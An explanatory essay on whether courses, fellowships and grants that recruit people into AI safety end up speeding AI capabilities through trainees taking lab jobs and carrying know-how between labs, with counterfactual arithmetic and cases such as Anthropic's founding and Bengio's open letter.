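# Does recruiting people into AI safety speed up AI capabilities through job changes?

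## How a safety programme could speed up AI capabilities

AI safety is the work of reducing the harm that advanced AI systems could do, above all catastrophic harm such as people losing control of them. Over the past decade, a network of courses, fellowships, grants and career advisers, called the safety pipeline, has developed to bring people into this work. The pipeline produces technically able people who understand modern AI, and the companies that build the most powerful systems also want to hire such people. Some trainees join those companies, and some of them end up making the systems more powerful.

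The pipeline's supporters know about the risk. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, is itself part of the pipeline. Its guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* says recruiting for AI safety may be the best thing a well-suited person can do. But it also says that a recruiter may steer someone into harmful work, and that some people think the field has mostly done harm so far, for instance by speeding up AI progress.

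### One career, two channels

In a hypothetical case, a software engineer at a bank, who has never trained an AI model, reads about the risks of AI and wins a place on a twelve-week safety fellowship. A frontier lab (a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general AI models) then hires her for its safety team. Eighteen months later she moves to the lab's pretraining team, which runs the long first stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous body of text. A year after that, a rival lab hires her to do the same job.

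MATS (2026), a fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London, offers twelve weeks of research with a stipend of $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and a computing budget. It welcomes technical applicants with no background in machine learning, and its mentors include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

When the engineer joins the pretraining team, capabilities work gains a skilled worker. If she would otherwise have stayed at the bank, a safety programme caused that gain by finding and training her. This labour-supply channel relies on general skills, such as programming, running experiments and interpreting the results, so she doesn't need to know any secrets.

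When she moves to the rival, she also takes knowledge that the first lab spent money to learn, such as which mixtures of training data worked, which promising ideas failed after three months of work, and how to keep a training run going when chips fail. She could write some of this down, but her contract probably forbids her to share it. Much of the rest is tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down and so spreads mainly when people move, and she may use it in her new job without noticing. If the rival advances faster as a result, the extra progress has come through the knowledge-transfer channel.

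When the engineer joins her first lab, she knows no other lab's secrets, except perhaps something a mentor from a lab let slip during the fellowship, which would be little compared with what people learn in years on the job. She can carry know-how between labs only from her next move onwards. Evidence about what workers carry between employers therefore applies to the later part of a trainee's career, and many recent trainees will not have reached that stage.

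The second channel can also operate when a safety researcher who has never worked on pretraining goes straight from one lab to another. She may have seen the first lab's unreleased models and the methods behind them, depending on how tightly that lab restricts access.

### The blurred border between safety and capabilities

Capabilities work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems more powerful. Safety work is meant to reduce the danger from them, and 80,000 Hours counts any work on reducing catastrophic risk from AI as safety work, including policy as well as technical research. Both definitions depend on the work's purpose, which is hard to observe from outside. An engineer who gets a model to follow instructions more reliably has made it safer in some respects, and also easier to sell. Testing whether a model could help someone design a virus necessarily also tests how much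 biology it has learned.

Safety research can also directly improve an AI system's general capabilities, a side effect called a capabilities externality. This differs from the effect of job changes because an engineer could cause it without leaving the safety team.

Anthropic introduced its fellowship as a pilot in which 10 to 15 people would work full-time on AI safety research. By September 2026 its tracks included safety, security, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and "ML Systems & Performance" (the engineering that makes models run well on their hardware), according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a careers notice from the University of Southern California's engineering school. Fellows on the last two tracks may well do safety projects, but they also practise skills that any capabilities team would pay for. Estimates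 of leakage will therefore depend on whether they count every fellow as a safety trainee or only those on the safety track.

A workable rule is to classify people by their team's main purpose, then check whether the conclusion still holds when the unclear teams are moved to the other category.

### Leakage as a difference

Leakage is capabilities progress that happens because of the safety pipeline and would not have happened without it. A count of former trainees on capabilities teams does not measure this. It leaves out the counterfactual, that is, what those people (and everyone else in the programme) would have done if the programme had not existed. For one person the sum is:

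leakage = her contribution to capabilities progress with the programme − her contribution without it

The pipeline's total effect on capabilities is the sum of its effects through everyone it reached, including people who never join a capabilities team, adjusted for any resulting changes in other people's jobs.

Suppose the engineer would have joined a pretraining team anyway, because she was bored at the bank and the labs were hiring. Then her leakage is about zero, and it could be negative, because she spent eighteen months on the safety team that she would otherwise have spent making models more powerful. The fellowship might still have sped up capabilities if it made her better at pretraining work or got her there sooner.

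If a recruit would otherwise have stayed outside AI, nearly all her capabilities work counts as an effect of the programme, though not quite all, because the lab would have hired someone else. The lab gains only the difference between her and the runner-up, which is small when good candidates are plentiful and large when they are scarce. According to 80,000 Hours, hundreds of people may apply for a safety job, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and the best candidate is often well ahead of the next. If pretraining teams recruit from a similar market, one extra strong engineer matters quite a lot. The runner-up may also take a job at another lab, in which case the industry still gains a worker.

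The effect is hard to estimate if she would otherwise have done academic research. As a doctoral student in machine learning, she would have published her results, and every lab could have used them without paying for the work, a benefit that economists call a knowledge spillover. Inside a lab, she would probably have more computing power and publish less. Whether AI advances faster with her in the lab or in the university depends on whether the extra computing power outweighs the reduced publishing, so her leakage might be most of her output or hardly any of it.

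A raw count of trainees who join capabilities teams can mislead. In a hypothetical programme, 10 of 100 trainees end up on capabilities teams, but 5 of those 10 would have gone there anyway. Another 4 trainees would have joined capabilities teams if the programme had not drawn them into safety for good. The programme therefore raises the number doing capabilities work from 9 to 10, so leakage through labour supply is one worker. If the programme had diverted nobody, the leakage would be five workers, and if it had diverted eight people, capabilities teams would have three fewer workers than without the programme.

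Supporters already reason like this about the benefits. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, had reached more than 7,000 people when 80,000 Hours made its estimate, and nearly 1,000 of them had full-time jobs in AI safety. 80,000 Hours assumed that the courses had made each person around 10% more likely to join the field, and so credited BlueDot with roughly 100 of those careers. There is some evidence that recruitment matters. 80,000 Hours cites a survey of several hundred people in the field, in which over 60% named a particular recruiting or training project among the most important influences on their path. But the survey covered only people in the field, so it cannot show what influenced those who left.

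A critic who blames the pipeline for every former trainee on a pretraining team ignores those who would have taken such a job anyway, a mistake that 80,000 Hours avoided. The pipeline could easily be responsible for a smaller share of its trainees' capabilities jobs than of their safety jobs, because AI companies can pay employees millions of dollars and so can find many strong engineers without a charity's help.

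### What the pipeline consists of

Many people enter AI safety through a short course. BlueDot's *About us* reports 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022 and 3,500 people trained in 2024. By late 2026, more than 10,000 had taken its free online courses, which also cover biosecurity. University groups do similar work. Beginners who want to try research can then apply to SPAR, a training programme that matches them with mentors. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, received 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500.

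Full-time fellowships are much harder to get into. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers. MATS has trained more than 500 researchers and is moving to three cohorts a year. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, had a record 74 people on its three-month fellowships in 2025.

Grants support people between these stages. BlueDot has awarded $12.6 million, some of it to people changing careers, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists a fund that gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, which has committed $50 million to Kairos over two years. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it said it expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants from its main funding partner in 2026, only some of it for training. Advisers such as 80,000 Hours direct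 people to openings.

Adding up the programmes' participants would count some people two or three times, since one person may do a BlueDot course, then SPAR, then MATS. Kairos and Constellation, another organisation that supports the field, provide a better total. They estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 safety researchers and around 300 people for other roles in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours.

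The fellowships are training, in one year, about as many people as the whole field employs. 80,000 Hours puts the full-time workforce at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025, and BlueDot's chief executive spoke in October 2026 of two to three thousand. Some fellows are students who will return to their degrees, and some will take a second fellowship. The field is growing quickly, but it would have to grow extremely fast to employ all the fellows, and the labs are an obvious place for the rest to look for work. The labs have few safety posts. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, judged investment in these posts to be close to a rounding error compared with the money for more powerful systems.

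Safety programmes' success figures don't show where participants who didn't take safety jobs went. Kairos traced around 80 former participants into full-time jobs, but it was looking for people at core AI safety organisations and checked that each employer fitted the mission, so its total would not include someone on a pretraining team. This matters more as programmes aim to recruit more people, and BlueDot's *Startup studio* argues that the field needs 100,000 full-time workers by 2030.

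### Two ways to estimate a counterfactual

Researchers can't observe what an engineer would have done after making a different career choice, so they look for comparable groups of people or firms to stand in for that missing case. Two research designs are common in studies of job mobility. Many of these studies use changes in the law on non-compete agreements, which are contracts that bar a worker from joining or founding a competitor for some time after leaving.

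Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that a new rule affects with the change in a group that it does not. Suppose a state stops enforcing non-competes, and inventions per thousand technical workers rise there from 50 to 62. Some of that rise might have happened without the law, so the method subtracts the rise in neighbouring states that kept their rules. If their figure goes from 48 to 55, the estimated effect of the law is 12 − 7 = 5. The states can start at different levels, but the method assumes that their figures would have changed by the same amount without the law. This assumption can fail, for example if the state changed its rules because its technology industry was already growing fast. The estimate will also be too high if the law drew inventors across the border, because that lowers the neighbours' figure.

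Instrumental variables address a different problem. Firms that hire many people from their rivals may also invent more, but the hiring may not be the cause, because a firm with good prospects will do both. The researcher needs an instrument, which is something that raises or lowers hiring and affects the firm's inventions in no other way. A change in non-compete law where the rivals are based might serve, if it makes their staff easier to hire and alters nothing else that matters to the firm. If the change leads to 10 extra hires and 2 extra inventions per firm, the estimate is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2 inventions per hire. If the law also makes the rivals themselves more or less inventive, it affects the firm's inventions by a second route, and the estimate is wrong by an unknown amount. The estimate also applies only to the hires that the law brought about, which may differ from other hires.

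A lottery among borderline applicants would be a nearly ideal way to measure how a safety fellowship affects careers, because chance alone would decide which of them received offers. MATS ranks its applicants instead, but its own analysis found that application materials account for at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. So the applicants just above the cutoff are probably much like the roughly 63 whom MATS put on its waiting list in summer 2026. Comparing where the two groups work a few years later would be better evidence of leakage into capabilities work than any count of alumni.

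### The questions that divide the two sides

People can agree on all of these definitions and still disagree about how serious leakage is, because they estimate certain quantities differently. One is how many trainees reach capabilities work who would not have got there otherwise. Another is how useful their training is once they arrive. The engineer's months of testing models for deception might make her a better pretraining researcher, or might be little more useful than the programming she learned at the bank.

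People also disagree about how much knowledge a researcher takes with her when she moves to a rival lab. She transfers little if the labs mostly know the same things already, but she could save the rival months of work if each lab has hard-won methods that the others lack.

Even a large transfer of knowledge between labs may only redistribute progress rather than increase the total. When an engineer moves to a rival, her first lab loses her skills. If the rival was behind and only catches up, the most advanced systems may arrive no sooner, though the leading lab may feel more pressure to hurry. But the frontier does advance if her move combines parts of a good idea that the two labs held separately.

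## The case that safety recruitment speeds up capabilities

Critics argue that the AI safety pipeline is good at finding able people and convincing them that AI matters more than their current work. Once these recruits have some research experience, many take jobs at frontier labs, which offer the highest pay, the most computing power and the most prestige. Because the labs mainly produce more capable models, critics conclude that donors who fund safety recruitment end up helping to staff the companies that make AI more dangerous.

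The argument depends mainly on how many of the people the labs hire would otherwise have stayed out of AI. Few people dispute that the labs pay well or that they put most of their effort into making models more capable.

Critics think that even a job on a safety team can speed up capabilities. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and that method made chatbots good enough to sell. Engineers can also take a test for dangerous abilities and train the next model to score higher on it. Critics also say that safety research makes a lab look responsible and so gives it an excuse to keep scaling. That excuse speeds up capabilities only if governments or the public would otherwise have held the lab back, which is hard to show.

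*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives a first-hand account of how a safety mission can draw people into capabilities work. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, largely because he believed that people who understood AI's risks should be the ones building it. He first used reinforcement learning to train models to operate a computer, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. Work like that makes models more useful, whatever the engineer's motives. He quit in the summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He is only one engineer, and he might have joined another lab if Anthropic had never existed.

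Some critics within effective altruism, the charitable movement that supplied much of the safety field's early staff and money, call the movement's AI safety work a talent programme for Anthropic. They accept that there is plenty of useful technical research to do outside the AI labs, but say that people tend to move to the labs anyway, and that a movement whose most admired members work at labs becomes reluctant to criticise them. Those who have moved include senior people such as Carlsmith, who left the funder now called Coefficient Giving to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude.

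One defender of the movement replied that its members do far more than their share of the unglamorous work. In this person's experience, members made up less than a quarter of a typical lab's trust and safety team but more than 80% of the people on the scrappiest safety projects. This doesn't really answer the charge, because labs are so much bigger than the small projects that members could be a minority on every lab team and still mostly work at labs.

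### Bengio's appeal to lab staff

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on deep learning, is the most prominent person to tell safety-minded staff to leave AI companies. His open letter, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), is addressed to the researchers he trained and to others who learned from his work.

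For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and he now calls this motivated reasoning. ChatGPT changed his mind by showing that AI was much further along than he had assumed. He wonders whether the world would be better off if he had listened sooner.

Bengio says he doesn't judge those who stay at the labs. He grants that they have real reasons, above all that lab staff have far more information and resources than the public and can use them to bring about change. But he asks them to consider honestly whether they want to take part in work that could be bringing humanity closer to disaster. He thinks the labs' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

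A week earlier he had briefed the United Nations Security Council on recent AI incidents, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who gave very similar speeches. He thinks their actions don't match their words. He says safety research has lost priority while the labs pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He accepts that shareholders, profits and competition constrain the chief executives, but he rejects the claim that America must build such systems before China, and each company's claim that it must be first because only it would use the technology morally. He argues that no country or company is ready to build them safely, and he doesn't expect enough regulation in time. He recalls the American offer of 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control, which collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the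 race first.

He also worries about fatalism. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, describing colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and simply tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible. Nolan (2026) reported the resignation in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

Bengio offers them somewhere else to work. In *Introducing LawZero*, he explained that he launched the non-profit research organisation in Montreal to put safety ahead of commercial demands. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and he said he had a plan to secure billions more. He wrote that LawZero and similar groups lack time and people. To anyone who truly puts safety first, he says "it is time for you to leave frontier AI companies".

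The letter is only indirect evidence of leakage. Bengio complains that safety staff don't slow the race enough, which could be true even if they don't speed it up at all. The loss he describes is mostly the work they could have done at a place like LawZero if they hadn't joined a lab. That loss would exist even if no trainee ever improved a model.

### The usual reasons for joining a lab

Some critics advise engineers never to take a job at a frontier lab, and they respond to each of the common reasons for taking one.

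The most obvious reason to do safety research at a lab is access to the newest models, huge amounts of computing power and excellent colleagues. Critics concede that labs have produced landmark safety research, including much of the work on what happens inside a model. But the same companies put far more effort into making models powerful, and critics doubt that one more safety researcher makes much difference. A researcher who discovers something important may also have signed an agreement that stops her from taking it elsewhere.

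Other people want to work at a lab so that they can raise the alarm. The critics expect labs to keep the most sensitive information among senior staff, and a new recruit will not be senior for years. A whistleblower also usually gets only one chance, since the company can move her away from sensitive work afterwards. She needs a clear moment to act, and the danger may grow too gradually to provide one.

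Critics tell people who hope to steer a lab from within that others have already tried. Many safety-focused researchers at OpenAI left because they lacked support or thought they could do better work elsewhere. Some newer evidence favours steering, because it shows that insiders can organise on a large scale. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. However, they turned to the government because each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is roughly what critics of steering had been saying.

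Critics of joining labs to gain experience say that anyone good enough for a lab research job can already do good research elsewhere, and that labs offer newcomers little mentoring.

The remaining argument for taking the job is that if a safety-minded researcher turns it down, someone less careful will take it. The critics point out that this works only if she is no better than her replacement at making models powerful but clearly better at making them safe. Both could easily be true on a safety team. On a pretraining team, the job is to make models more powerful, so the argument fails if she is better at the job than her replacement.

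### How OpenAI staff founded Anthropic

Critics' favourite example is Anthropic. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), the siblings said that seven people moved together from OpenAI at the beginning of 2021 to make what Daniela Amodei called a "focused research bet" with a small group who agreed about AI and its safety. Dario Amodei wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune (2023). Anthropic's early investors included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both major donors to AI safety, so the safety community provided money as well as people.

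Anthropic always planned to train large models, which is capabilities work, and to study their safety. Daniela Amodei described capabilities as the central pillar, with safety research wrapped around it. In 2022 Dario Amodei said the company should build models close to the state of the art but should not race ahead, build bigger models than everyone else or stir up excitement about them.

By late 2026 Anthropic was one of the leading AI companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, put its share price at $98.85 on 30 November, up from $83 when it went public. According to Zarkesh, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause capabilities progress unilaterally under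 certain conditions. Zarkesh thinks good intentions drove much of this. Employees who believe their company is the most responsible one have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can more easily justify almost any compromise that does so.

### Whether Anthropic's founding sped up AI

The founders didn't need a safety programme to enter capabilities work. Dario Amodei entered AI in 2014 because he hoped it would speed up medical research, and the group helped build GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, before leaving. Few of today's training programmes existed then. If the founders had stayed, they would probably have kept building larger models, with more computing power than a start-up could afford. Their departure may have slowed progress on the most advanced models for a year or two, since OpenAI lost some of the people who built GPT-3.

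The larger effect would come from adding a competitor. Economists have found in other industries that employees who start a firm often take valuable know-how with them. A new firm also attracts investors and staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. Critics can fairly take this as evidence that a reputation for safety helps a lab hire. But Amodei also describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. People with offers from several AI companies would mostly have worked in AI anyway, so hiring them moves talent between labs without adding much to the total.

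Anthropic probably didn't speed up its rivals much in its first two years. By March 2022, Dario Amodei could already list language models from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google, and others of similar size from China, South Korea and Israel. ChatGPT set off the commercial boom that November, some months before Anthropic released a chatbot to the public.

The case is much stronger for later years, when Anthropic was at or near the front. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic significantly accelerated the race by advancing the frontier and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. He adds that it helped Chinese developers, who could train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's models (distillation). Amodei partly agrees, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Neither estimates the size of the effect, but their agreement that it exists is fairly good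 evidence of its direction, because Zarkesh is a former employee with doubts and Amodei is a chief executive with strong reason to deny it.

It is unclear how much of Anthropic's acceleration of capabilities should be attributed to the safety pipeline. The pipeline didn't train the founders, but it has since supplied staff, and safety donors helped fund the company's start. If Anthropic could have hired equally good people without the pipeline, most of the acceleration would have happened anyway.

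Safe Superintelligence is a second, weaker example. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had helped lead its research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. He left in May 2024 and started the new company the next month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to build a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, and to sell nothing before then. By September, investors had put in $1 billion. Concern about safety was again a reason for founding a well-funded lab. But Sutskever had been a leading capabilities researcher for more than a decade and would probably have advanced AI wherever he worked. A company with nothing to sell also puts less commercial pressure on its rivals. Commenting on *Pacing the Frontier*, Sutskever wrote that the power of future AI will call for unprecedented measures like those in the statement, but warned that carrying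 them out badly could make things worse.

### Anthropic's defence of working at the frontier

The founders' original defence was that large models have safety problems that small ones lack, so researchers need large models to study them. In the 2022 interview, Dario Amodei gave the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with five billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) always got the sum wrong, while one with a hundred billion got it right 70 or 80% of the time. If abilities can appear that suddenly, dangerous ones might too, and nobody could find them by studying smaller models. This is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to the newest models, but a weaker reason for their employer to build those models first.

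Amodei also makes a broader, strategic defence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic has tried to take a middle way by showing that a careful company can succeed, so that AI companies compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and he says that when recruits mention a responsible practice to the companies they rejected, those companies almost always become more interested in it. He admits that Anthropic can influence other companies without leading the field, though less strongly.

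Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the strategy draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even the best current safety practices woefully inadequate.

A simple calculation shows what they disagree about. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) imagines that advanced AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly and a 60% chance if another company does. On those numbers, stopping alone looks like a bad bet. But the comparison assumes that the others would go just as fast without Anthropic. Suppose instead that they would feel less pressure, take more time and have a 70% chance of success. If p is the probability that Anthropic leads, then:

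chance of success with Anthropic in the race = 0.8p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.2p

This is higher than 0.7 only if p, Anthropic's chance of leading, is more than a half. If the race to the top raises the other companies' chance from 60% to 65%, p only has to be more than a third. These percentages are invented, but small changes in them reverse the answer, and nobody has measured how much pressure Anthropic puts on its rivals or how much its good example influences them.

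Zarkesh doubts that Anthropic can judge these quantities fairly. The less its staff trust OpenAI, the better their own acceleration looks, so they have an incentive to stay pessimistic about their competitors. He noticed how much this had affected his own thinking only after he left the company.

### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the company wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably pursues its developers' intended aims. No incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

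The effect on capabilities is probably much smaller than six weeks, because the company's research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If Anthropic's presence has brought the frontier forward by even one month, a three-day delay offsets a tenth of that.

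Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. Lifland thinks this could matter more. He estimates that keeping to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Häggström had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he scathingly likened Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85 km/h.

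Some readers of the announcement suspected that the pause fell in a natural gap between training runs. Others thought such a public deception would be too risky because an employee would expose it. Despite his criticism, Zarkesh considers the delay a real sacrifice and gives Anthropic credit for moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. That transfer reverses the labour-supply channel, and it could matter more than the delay if the company doesn't hire replacements.

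### Objections to the labs and objections to training

Most of these critics want more people to work on AI safety, but outside frontier labs. Bengio is recruiting for LawZero. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes moving to METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems for danger. The critics who tell engineers to refuse every lab job also recommend METR, as well as other independent research groups, government institutes and policy organisations. All of these places need people with the skills the fellowships teach.

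Critics who call safety work a talent programme for Anthropic come closest to objecting to training itself. They say programmes teach research that depends heavily on the labs and their models, so a lab becomes the natural next employer. If they are right, advising trainees to go elsewhere will not help much, because the programme has already prepared them for a lab. The objection applies much less to a fellowship in AI policy, or in testing models from outside the labs, than to one in which lab employees supervise research on their own company's systems.

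## The case that the effect is small or worth its price

Most defenders of the safety pipeline accept that some trainees end up making AI more powerful. They argue that so many people already work on capabilities that a few more hardly matter, whereas a few more safety researchers matter a lot. They also think that the labs would have hired other people anyway, that the pipeline draws some people away from capabilities work, and that safety researchers can do things inside a lab that nobody can do outside it.

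### A small share of a large workforce

If there were 1,000 safety researchers and 20,000 capabilities researchers, one more safety researcher would add 0.1% to the safety workforce, and one more capabilities researcher would add 0.005% to the capabilities workforce. The safety recruit's proportional contribution would be twenty times as large. These numbers are invented, but the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers is plausible. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, a 2023 forum post by an organiser of MIT's student AI safety group, put the real ratio at around 20 to 1.

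This comparison assumes that the danger depends on the ratio of safety effort to capabilities effort. That is reasonable if each doubling of effort brings about the same amount of progress, because 1% more people then helps a small field as much as a large one. If a programme sends s people into safety and c into capabilities, the ratio becomes:

(1,000 + s) ÷ (20,000 + c)

The ratio of safety to capabilities researchers starts at 0.05 and rises as long as the programme sends fewer than twenty people into capabilities for each one it sends into safety. If the test is whether this ratio rises, a fellowship that placed ten graduates on pretraining teams for every one in safety would pass, which is a good reason to doubt the test.

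Its weakness is that the two kinds of work may not trade off so neatly. Faster capabilities progress leaves less time, and some safety work needs time more than it needs people. One experiment has to wait for the results of another, and a law can take years to pass. A hundred capabilities researchers might build something dangerous before ten thousand safety researchers had found a way to control it. Let h be the harm from 1% more capabilities effort divided by the benefit from 1% more safety effort. The programme then does more good than harm only if:

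s ÷ c > h ÷ 20

If h is 1, one safety researcher makes up for almost twenty capabilities researchers. If h is 20, the programme needs more safety researchers than capabilities researchers, and if h is 200, it needs more than ten times as many.

Some people also matter far more than others. A programme that puts 100 people into safety jobs adds 10% to the imaginary safety workforce. But if one other graduate founds a lab that does as much for capabilities as 2,000 average researchers, the gain disappears even when h is 1. Some supporters of recruitment concede that if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic is attributed to recruitment, it may well have done more harm than good so far. Others answer that anyone who counts the harms that broadly must count the benefits just as broadly, including a community that had thought about the problem for years before governments started asking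 for advice.

Safety-minded recruits may be better than the average capabilities researcher, even if they never found an organization. One critic thinks that people who take superintelligence seriously are better at working out what to build next, and that this helped Anthropic catch up with its larger rivals.

The shares argument also gets weaker as the pipeline succeeds. With 5,000 safety researchers, a recruit adds only 0.02% to the safety workforce, four times what a capabilities recruit adds to the capabilities workforce. Time also becomes more valuable as the field grows. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, that if ChatGPT had come a year or two later, the extra safety research would have been fairly insignificant because the field was so small. He may be right about 2022, but by the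 same reasoning, losing a month now means losing thousands of months of work.

### The one-in-twenty estimate

A reader of *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* asked its author how much capabilities research such recruiting produces compared with safety research. The author guessed that university safety groups add the work of about one median capabilities researcher for every twenty median safety researchers, with a range of one per ten to one per fifty, but didn't "really trust" these numbers. The author based the guess on the view that these groups rarely create new interest in AI among students, and would have guessed a worse ratio a few months or years earlier, when the groups probably did more to spread excitement about AI.

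In the imaginary world, twenty safety researchers and one capabilities researcher would add 2% to safety and 0.005% to capabilities, so the programme would fail only if h were more than 400. The author thought recruiting might be worthwhile even if it produced more than ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, though again without much confidence. For the ratio to reach ten to one, the guess of one capabilities researcher for every twenty safety researchers would have to be too low by a factor of about 200.

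So the guess can be very rough and still support the author's conclusion, as long as the break-even point, which is also a guess, is about right. MATS wrote in 2023 that adding one of its median scholars to safety work would make up for adding five to ten median capabilities researchers, and another supporter has since suggested a hundred. None of these figures comes from data, and someone who thinks that safety research achieves little and that losing time does great harm could reasonably put the break-even point far lower.

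Several readers doubted the estimate. One would have been surprised if the true share of capabilities work were as low as one in ten, and knew people who had come through safety programmes, couldn't or wouldn't get safety jobs, and went into capabilities instead. Another had heard MATS participants joke that they would have to go into capabilities too. Readers also pointed out that students take years to settle into careers, so the groups' effects would mostly come later.

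The estimate also covers only university groups. A fellowship gives people months of research practice, often with a mentor from a lab, and could have a very different ratio. Career records are better evidence of that ratio than guesses are.

### Whether the lab would have hired someone else

Defenders of recruiting people into AI safety stress that a lab that hires a trainee could have hired the runner-up instead, but how much the trainee adds depends on how good the runner-up is and whether the lab has a fixed number of posts. Suppose the trainee would produce 100 units of work a year. If the lab has one post and the runner-up would produce 95 units, hiring her adds 5. If the runner-up would produce only 50, hiring her adds 50. If the lab hires everyone above a certain standard, she adds all 100 because she takes nobody's place.

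80,000 Hours could use this argument to defend its own work, but rejects it. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised August 2024) argues that a job offer is some evidence that the candidate would do the work better than the next person. It takes the labs' high salaries and fast hiring as signs that they are short of talent, in which case more good candidates would mean more work gets done. It adds that people should avoid harmful work even if someone else would do it. That last point is a reason for an engineer to turn down the job, but it doesn't affect how much leakage her acceptance would cause.

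Replacement reduces the pipeline's benefits as well as its harms. If a trainee takes a safety job that someone equally good would have taken, she adds little to safety. Replacement therefore favors the pipeline only if safety jobs are harder to fill than capabilities jobs. That is plausible at a charity, which can't match the labs' pay and may find nobody suitable for a senior role. It is much less plausible for a lab's own safety team.

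A related defence of MATS is that most of its scholars would have worked in AI anyway. In 2023 its median scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS also tried to put off people who simply wanted a career in AI by advertising mainly through safety groups, asking applicants difficult questions about AI safety, and paying much less than an industry internship would. But it now advertises more widely, and scholars who are new to machine learning are less likely to have been heading for AI already.

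Two of MATS's claims are also in tension. It valued a safety researcher so highly partly because it thought most capabilities researchers do pointless things like image generation. If so, many of its scholars who would have worked in AI anyway would have done equally harmless work. If a fellowship teaches one of them to work on advanced language models and she later joins a pretraining team, it has contributed to capabilities even though she was always going to work in AI.

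### Drawing people out of capabilities work

Each researcher the pipeline draws out of capabilities work reduces its leakage. If MATS is right about its scholars, other AI employers have lost many of the scholars who now do safety research.

One proposal was to recruit every capabilities researcher into safety through one-to-one conversations, with each recruit then mentoring others. Its proponent compared capabilities work to fossil fuels and hoped that safety could become the more prestigious career, even if it paid less.

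A critic of the plan pointed out that more than 10,000 people had attended a single machine-learning conference in 2019 and that, counting engineers, there were hundreds of thousands of people to persuade. Talking to them all would take at least that many hours. The critic added that several leading researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments about AI risk without changing their minds, and that some people who heard that AI might become extremely powerful would want to build it first. A supporter replied that fewer than 1,000 people made most of the progress in general capabilities, so a campaign could concentrate on them. That makes the plan more feasible, though the labs would presumably pay most to keep these people.

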